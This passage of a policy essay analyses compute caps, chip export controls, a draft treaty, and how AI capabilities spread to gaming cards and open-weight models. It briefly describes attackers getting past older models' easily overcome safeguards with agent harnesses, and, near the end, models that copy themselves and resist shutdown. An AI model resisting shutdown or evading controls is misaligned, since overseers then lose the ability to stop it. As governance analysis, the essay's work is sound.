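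This cap avoids the main weakness of a training compute threshold because it covers all of a developer's experiments together, and a developer that trains good models with little compute still needs experiments to find out how. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any restriction on AI research needs audited figures on how developers use their compute, because the easiest way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Anthropic has already published a few figures on its compute and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers from inside the company.

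The hardest step is deciding which jobs count as capabilities work. Research on making a model follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing an important one. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but that would also restrict safety research and serving customers.

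Auditing has to be very accurate at this scale. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If a company with 1.2 million H100 equivalents hid 6% of them, it could use those 72,000 chips to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 40 days.

A cap on the percentage of compute used for research also allows more research compute as the company grows. Lowering the share from 64% to 15% cuts research compute to less than a quarter of its original amount. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace a company would return to the original amount after about a year.

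An alternative is a deployment lag, which restricts the models a company can use for research. With a six-month lag, a company could use only models at least six months old to develop new ones. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap on R&D compute about as good or slightly better, because it slows research immediately. Ideally, they would use both, since a lag has more effect in the long run.

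All of this depends on auditors knowing which companies to visit. A group with a few hundred chips and a published method could work on more capable models without ever being subject to the cap.

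## Would controls on chips still work if small clusters were enough?

Even a group too small for any audit has to get chips, so governments can try to restrict who can buy them or monitor how their owners use them.

### Why chips are a point of control

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Thousands of chips in one building use so much power that they are hard to hide. A chip can be in only one place, whereas any number of people can copy a trained model. Computing power is also easy to measure, and very few companies make the chips.

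*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how concentrated the supply of AI chips is. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the processors' finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips use.

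Most of these advantages disappear if eight gaming cards are enough. Eight RTX 5090s draw 4.6 kilowatts, less than many home chargers for electric cars, so an electricity company wouldn't notice them and they wouldn't show up in satellite images. Shops sell the cards to anyone, and a government can't easily collect the ones people already own. Each card's speed is still easy to measure, but nobody keeps a list of how many each person has.

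The concentration of supply would be least affected, because gaming cards also come from Nvidia and TSMC. Governments could use it to influence future cards, but not those already sold. Even with future cards, they would have one fewer bottleneck to control, since gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries until a new rule restricted this on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls says the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

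Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to five more countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, unless the customer is American.

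The rule immediately led Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, to drop a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

Chinese chips can't fill the gap soon. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and they expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's total production this year to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, mainly because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

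American policy could narrow the gap faster than Huawei can. Since January 2026 the US has reviewed export licences case by case for some older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, instead of normally refusing them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

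Chinese developers have done well with less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems, though Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, also reports allegations that the company copied abilities from American models and used restricted chips. If the allegations are true, K3 is weaker evidence of what a developer could do without copying or restricted chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that the chip shortage led Chinese companies to invent many of the efficiency methods they have since published. If so, export controls may have helped lower the amount of compute everyone needs.

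Efficient developers still want more chips. Moonshot plans to make its next model, Kimi K4, much larger than K3 and has been looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

### Delaying a rival or denying a capability

Export controls can keep a rival behind the frontier for as long as they hold, but can only briefly delay it from reaching any particular capability. Suppose a country has 4% as much compute as the leader, roughly Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. If training compute grows fivefold a year in both countries and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The country then stays about 14 months behind (ln(25) / ln(15) years).

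Now suppose the controls work perfectly and the country gets no more chips. Efficiency gains alone still make up the 25-fold difference in ln(25) / ln(3) years, or just under three years, which lets the country match the models the leader has today. By then the leader has about 2,800 times as much effective compute as it started with. The controls have greatly increased the leader's advantage, but they have delayed the country in reaching the original capability by less than two years.

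The limit in the November rule shows the same difference. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so a company that stayed under the limit couldn't keep up with the frontier. But if the compute needed for the same capability fell tenfold a year, matching that run's capability two years later would take only 10^24 FLOP, which the same chips could complete in 39 days.

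Small numbers of chips are also hard to keep out of a country. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported deal for 32 servers of banned chips, though Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, equivalent to about 640 H100s. So few chips hardly affect the balance between two countries, but they could be more than enough for a fixed capability that now takes little compute to reproduce.

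### A draft treaty

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI goes much further than export controls. It would bind the US, China and as many other countries as possible, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the ceiling Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. Further training of an existing model may use up to 10^23 FLOP, again with approval above 10^22. The fine-tuning of Covenant-72B used 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would not have needed approval.

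Chips would have to be in declared facilities if they belong to a cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners of small clusters would move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it correctly. If inspectors couldn't verify how a facility was using its chips, the facility would have to switch them off.

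The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two thresholds and how soon Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register the clusters. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which is about 2.5 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic at 40%.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
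| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

The limit of 16 is a compromise, because a smaller cluster would take years to complete a banned training run and very few private individuals own a larger one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, but expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Smuggling adds to the problem, and they estimate that it has already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

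The draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods, training across scattered machines, better AI chips, and any other approach to AI that seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

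They dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, because efficiency gains would otherwise make the limits on chips useless. But the chip limits do little to enforce the research limits. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, found that about half of a set of past innovations needed no more than eight H100s, which is half the size of the largest cluster the draft would allow without registration. Enforcement would therefore depend mainly on watching people.

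Existing AI models make controls on chips harder to enforce, because a model can do research on chips that are officially only running it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues didn't think models were capable enough for this to matter much. That assumption is out of date, now that METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to help from AI.

### How quickly the limit has to shrink

If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, the largest unmonitored cluster also has to become three times smaller each year to give the same protection. An RTX 5090 has about 21% of an H100's 16-bit speed, so a limit of 16 H100s is equivalent to about 75 gaming cards. After t years, the equivalent limit is

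75 / r^t

cards, where r is the yearly fall in the compute needed. It reaches a single card in just under four years if r is 3, and in just under two if r is 10.

A smaller limit covers many more owners. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which small clusters far outnumber large ones:

number of clusters above size x = N × (16 / x)^α

Here x is measured in H100s, N is the number of clusters above the original limit, and α describes how quickly clusters become more common as they get smaller. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share implies that the world had about 14 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If the largest cluster had 500,000 of them and α is between 0.8 and 1, N is roughly 30,000 to 80,000. This estimate is rough because nobody has counted small clusters.

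| Years | Limit at 3-fold a year | Clusters above it | Limit at 10-fold a year | Clusters above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s, or 75 gaming cards | 30,000–80,000 | 16 H100s, or 75 gaming cards | 30,000–80,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 H100s, or 25 cards | 70,000–240,000 | 1.6 H100s, or 8 cards | 190,000–800,000 |
| 2 | 1.8 H100s, or 8 cards | 170,000–720,000 | 0.16 H100s, or under 1 card | 1.2–8 million |
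| 4 | 0.2 H100s, or 1 card | 1–6.5 million | 0.0016 H100s, or a laptop | Most computers |

For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Moving small clusters into shared data centres would limit the number of places to inspect, but the authorities would still have to find every owner. The owners are mostly companies and universities at a threshold of 16 H100s, but include small businesses and keen hobbyists at the equivalent of eight gaming cards. The formula describes AI clusters, so it probably undercounts at the bottom of the table, where the controls would cover everyone with a fast gaming computer.

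Delay in signing the treaty also increases the number of clusters to find. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. With α close to 1, the number of clusters above any fixed limit grows at about the same rate. If the limit also has to fall to a third of its level each year, each year of delay means about ten times as many clusters to find. Once the treaty was in force, this growth would matter much less, because new AI chips would go straight from the factory to declared sites.

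The limit could last longer if small training runs improve more slowly. If they improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, the low end of the range that seemed likely for someone training from scratch on public text, the limit would take nearly 11 years to shrink to one RTX 5090. A successful ban on research would extend this further, but it would have to stop discoveries everywhere, and a single new method as important as the Transformer could remove several years of safety margin.

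Some of the margin may already be gone. Magic's run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining loss used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty would require approval for this run, but an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could complete it in under four months at the speeds in the earlier table.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre suggests that an international agency could reduce the permitted amount of computation as algorithms improve. Under Scher and colleagues' later draft treaty, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a limit immediately if there was a security risk, but after thirty days the change would need the agreement of both the US and China. Lowering a limit would be easier than finding all the extra clusters it would cover.

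### Limits on memory

The 16-H100 limit also caps memory at 1,280 GB, to make it harder to train a model across many small sites. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model of 80 billion parameters. Gaming cards reach the memory limit before the limit on speed, because 40 RTX 5090s have 1,280 GB between them. Every participant in the Covenant-72B run would have exceeded the treaty's limit, since eight B200s have the computing power of about 20 H100s.

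A limit on memory might not have to shrink as fast as one on speed. According to the Chinchilla formulas, the best size for a model grows roughly with the square root of the compute used to train it. If the compute needed fell 81-fold over four years, the model would be about nine times smaller, and the memory limit would fall to 142 GB. That is more memory than four RTX 5090s have, while the speed limit would have fallen to the speed of one. This assumes that better methods don't change the best balance between model size and data, but they might.

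A memory limit would slow forbidden training but not prevent it, because software can split a model between machines or move parts of it to slower storage. The limit would also affect people who only run models. If it were cut to a third each year, it would fall below 512 GB in under two years and would then cover the Apple desktop on which ServeTheHome's reviewers run a large Qwen model.

### Mechanisms built into chips

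Owners might be able to keep chips at home if the chips could transmit information about themselves, such as their location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a chip whose rough location can be verified by how quickly it answers messages from servers around the world. The paper also proposes limiting the links between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still send answers to users, since text takes up little data, but it couldn't efficiently exchange updates with other groups in a large training run.

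Another proposal is a meter that counts a chip's operations. Ansari describes a design with thousands of tiny security circuits, each of which counts down an allowance and stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. But nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

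That adds up to five and a half to eight years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the cluster limit will have fallen below a single RTX 5090 before the meters are widespread. Adding a security device to existing chips could be quicker. Scher and colleagues think this might take one or two years for chips that authorities already track, but that doesn't help with gaming cards in private homes. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may soon become less concentrated, which would make it harder for governments to get every manufacturer to include a meter.

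### Extending control to gaming cards

Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls, to protect privacy and avoid giving governments too much power. Scher and colleagues agree. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively, and think doing so would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

A meter on a gaming card would have to distinguish training a model from playing a game, editing a film or running a scientific simulation. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only in data centres whose operators cooperated. Suppose an agency monitored 10 million gaming cards, of which 1,000 were training forbidden models, and its software misclassified 5% of those 1,000 and 5% of the rest. The software would correctly flag 950 cards and wrongly flag about 500,000. To tell them apart, investigators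 would have to look at what people were doing on their own computers, and in some cases search their homes.

Governments could offer to buy the cards instead, as Scher and colleagues suggest for AI chips. Ten million cards at $2,000 each would cost $20 billion, less than the estimated cost of the New Carlisle data centre. The bigger obstacle is that people who wanted to train a forbidden model would keep their cards, so a voluntary scheme would mostly remove cards from people who had no such plans.

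Restricting new cards would be less intrusive, because governments could deal with a few manufacturers instead of millions of owners. Governments could require the cards to have less memory, slower AI arithmetic or a built-in meter. Scher and colleagues mention that the treaty might eventually have to restrict research into consumer hardware that is good at training AI. But the circuits that do AI arithmetic also improve the graphics in games, and extra memory is useful for film-making and science, so limiting either would give ordinary users worse computers. Older cards would also keep working for years.

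Even strict limits on training would not stop people from running models that others have already trained. Scher and colleagues therefore want their agreement to take effect before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control every chip that could run it, and Qwen4-35B-A3B already runs on a single gaming graphics card.

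## What can still be done once a dangerous capability runs on ordinary computers?

A government can stop people from training a dangerous model much more easily than it can stop them from using one that already exists. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of MIRI, is based on this difference. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. To prevent its use, inspectors would have to find every small cluster that could hold a copy.

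Even if a developer deletes a model, nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain. Developers spread a model's parameters over many chips during training and save them repeatedly. The best open-weight models take up about 1 TB, so a copy fits on an external hard drive or in the memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse:

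- algorithms keep getting more efficient;
- a new approach to AI needs far less compute, or models become dangerous by running for longer;
- somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model;
- somebody publishes or steals its parameters;
- somebody releases a model that can copy itself and keep running without human help.

Algorithmic progress belongs on the list because a government can buy back chips but can't make researchers forget a method. Barnett expects controls on compute to become infeasible eventually if progress continues, for example once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Researchers can't be made to forget methods for training on scattered machines either, yet Barnett rates such training only as difficult to reverse, perhaps because governments have some ways to counter it, such as limits on memory.

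MIRI favours an international halt to frontier development. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements. Barnett advises governments to act early because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. This worry is reasonable, but it would have supported restrictions in any earlier year too, so it doesn't help a government decide when the benefits of restrictions outweigh the harms.

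### About a year to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread an "adaptation buffer". There are fairly direct measurements of this buffer for hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a July estimate that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reports a similar figure.

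Those open-weight models are too large for a gaming card. In 2025, it took roughly three to nine more months for similar abilities to appear in a model that fits on one card, so a hacking ability should reach a single card about 7 to 16 months after the release of the first frontier model that has it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot published in November, did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, from June. If the 2025 delay holds, a model on one gaming card will do the same between February and August 2027. It could take longer, because small models are worse at long tasks.

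Criminals can rent servers to run the large version, so they don't have to wait for that. For them the interval is only about five months. For someone who wants to train such a model from scratch on a few gaming cards, it is much longer, perhaps a decade.

Defenders can start before a model's release if somebody predicts what it will be able to do. Toner thinks the interval for making known pathogens has already begun, because OpenAI said its Deep Research models were close to giving novices meaningful help. Deep Research came out in February 2025. With a lag of 6 to 12 months, models that run on a gaming card would have matched it by early 2026, but the lag is probably longer in biology because these models have poor factual knowledge.

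### Testing frontier models as a warning

Tests of today's frontier models show roughly what models on small hardware will be able to do in a year or so. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one in every completed run, although the testers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, never broke into it.

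AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result is a poor guide to what ordinary customers can do with them. It does give a good idea of what people could do with a future open-weight equivalent, because they could remove its safeguards themselves.

Testing has support from people who disagree about how to regulate AI. Barnett wants developers to have to report dangerous capabilities to governments. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose most restrictions on AI companies in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but they consider voluntary tests before release a mild measure that could give defenders more time. Governments can also test foreign models, as Britain and the United States did jointly in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

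Tests are useful only if someone acts on their warnings, but the main objection is that they can miss abilities that people find later. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A published model that fails a test in January might therefore pass it in June with the same parameters but better software around them.

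### Strengthening defences first

Anthropic tried to use the interval for defence in spring 2026. In April it announced that Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself. Partners in its Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix bugs before the public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, which runs on most servers, later patched over a thousand flaws in one month.

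A patch protects only the people who install it, and installing it can cause problems. Widespread patching of AI-discovered flaws appears to have partly caused recent outages in the United States (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks defenders are at a disadvantage. An attacking agent can easily tell whether a break-in worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defending agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and a mistake can shut down the system it is protecting. A person therefore has to review each defensive action, while attackers can let their agents act without this review.

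Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which can't afford it themselves. The best objection comes from their own essay, where they say that this work needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, and that they doubt the American government is good at any of that.

Defenders against biological weapons can concentrate on the physical steps, because an attack takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. This screening works equally well whether the customer's instructions came from a model in a data centre, a model on a gaming card or a textbook. However, an attacker can get around it by finding one supplier that doesn't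 check.

Toner, who doesn't claim expertise in biosecurity, also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease more closely and developing vaccines that work against many strains. A government could buy masks within a year. Researchers have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades, so a year or so won't be long enough unless they are already close to having one.

### Whether to publish the parameters

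A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and refuse dangerous requests. It can do neither once people run the model on their own hardware, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out. It also cannot recall the parameters. However, AISI notes that open-weight models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to a particular job and do some kinds of safety research.

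Toner supports holding back open versions of new frontier models for months or years, but not trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading. Barnett goes further and wants governments to prevent the release of any catastrophically dangerous model. Kapoor and Narayanan object that a lasting ban would require government licences for new models and restrictions on both downloads and online access.

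Delaying publication also works only if nearly everyone who could publish agrees to it. Suppose three developers can match a dangerous frontier model after five, seven and nine months. If the first keeps its model private, publication is delayed by only two months, because the second publishes instead. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American law could do little by itself.

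Developers of open models have sometimes caught up quickly. Moonshot released Kimi 2.5 about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. According to an article in Lawfare, independent testers found Kimi competitive on structured security tasks, though worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. A short delay in release still seems worthwhile for a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything already available, provided defenders get access in the meantime.

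### Restricting efficiency research

Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Like MIRI's draft treaty, the paper suggests tracking and interviewing leading researchers, who are so few that it might be hard to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified laboratories. Barnett also accepts that watching people would achieve much less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

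A ban on publishing would be milder than a ban on research. The leading closed labs already keep their best methods secret, so the ban would mostly affect universities and the developers of open models. It would slow the followers more than the leaders, which would suit a government trying to lengthen the interval before others catch up. If it reduced the yearly fall in the compute needed from threefold to twofold, a thousandfold fall would take ten years instead of just over six. The leaders would also get further ahead, and outsiders would know less about how their models work.

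Kapoor and Narayanan compare such measures to the American government's attempt to control encryption software. The government restricted exports, proposed that companies build in secret access for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption code. Court rulings and later governments undid most of this, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. The comparison shows how restrictions on software can fail and how much harm they can do. It is weaker evidence about research that might help someone kill millions of people, because a wrong decision there could do far more harm.

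### Liability and ordinary law

Governments can also punish people who misuse AI, whatever hardware they use. Kapoor and Narayanan give a precedent from 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer rules that place the burden on whoever is responsible for the harm.

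Ordinary criminal law already covers hacking and making biological weapons, and enforcing it doesn't require inspecting home computers. But it works mainly by deterrence, so it does little to stop a criminal in a country that won't extradite hackers or a terrorist who expects to die.

Liability could instead make developers pay for harm their models help to cause. This would give a large company a reason to test a model carefully before publishing it. It would have less effect on a small developer, who couldn't pay for a disaster, and none on an anonymous person who fine-tunes a published model and shares the result. Barnett's monitoring plan is for governments that want much more certainty than liability offers.

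### The case for wide access

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the spread of AI blocks useful applications along with harmful ones and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It recommends that governments do more to help society cope with AI that has already spread.

Wide access also limits the power of whoever controls the best models. If only a few companies and governments could run them, everyone else would need their permission to use them. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on AI would permanently expand the state's power over what people may build, publish and research. Toner asks readers to imagine a nuclear bomb that needs less uranium every year. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

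Defenders benefit from access too. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan say these programs became mainly defensive tools because defenders also had them and knew their own systems better than attackers did. They add that the early internet was much less orderly, and teenagers could take down major websites.

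Defenders as a group also have far more hardware than attackers, so they can run many more copies of a model. A software company can use this advantage to search its code before attackers do, but the search has to be very thorough. Suppose a program has 200 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding any particular one. If the company fixes 90% of them, 20 remain, and the attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If it fixes 99%, the chance falls to about 10%.

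The weakness of this argument is that the defender with the most hardware usually isn't the one under attack. A distant data centre does little to protect a hospital with old software and two technicians unless somebody uses the data centre to fix the hospital's software and somebody else installs the fixes.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Both sides can find support in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using programs that security professionals had written to test their own defences. These programs direct an AI model through the stages of a break-in, and attackers combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission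 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

People who worry about open weights predicted this. Johnson quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike as saying that attackers get good results from older models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In one case, an attacker gave a model the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked it to find a way in. Within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw that lets outsiders send commands to a website's database. A gaming card running a 27-billion-parameter model can write about 650,000 tokens in that time, so a home computer would probably be fast enough for a similar attack.

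Supporters of wide access can point out that the attackers used no new weaknesses, and that the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks are also easy to detect because the agents try so many things, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. Its figures may already be missing quieter attacks, since those are harder to detect.

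The report doesn't say how many attackers used open models and how many bought stolen access to closed ones, so we can't tell from it how much a ban on open weights would have helped. A ban on new releases would not have affected the older models. Better software for directing those models seems to have made them more dangerous long after their release. Toner thought this was one way the interval could turn out to be too short.

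The attacks most weaken the case for relying on defenders to prepare in time. In June, British and American intelligence agencies and their allies warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software companies responded with record numbers of patches. The defences worked where people had put them in place, but many organisations still hadn't fixed well-known weaknesses when the attacks increased in September.

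### Dangers that leave no time to adapt

The case for delaying a model's release is much stronger if the model could help with a biological attack than if it could help with a cyberattack. People can recover from most cyberattacks and learn from them, but a single biological attack could kill millions before anyone had learned from it.

Toner is also less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves. She suspects that many who call for strict limits on access are really worried about this and want a delay of a year or two rather than a permanent ban. If so, they disagree with her less than they appear to.

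Barnett's concern goes beyond misuse, since the paper counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a more dangerous one. If such a model could also copy itself to new computers and resist being shut down, ordinary defences might be useless. Barnett cites a study by the research organisation RAND that considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even those measures might fail, because some data centres have shielding against such pulses.
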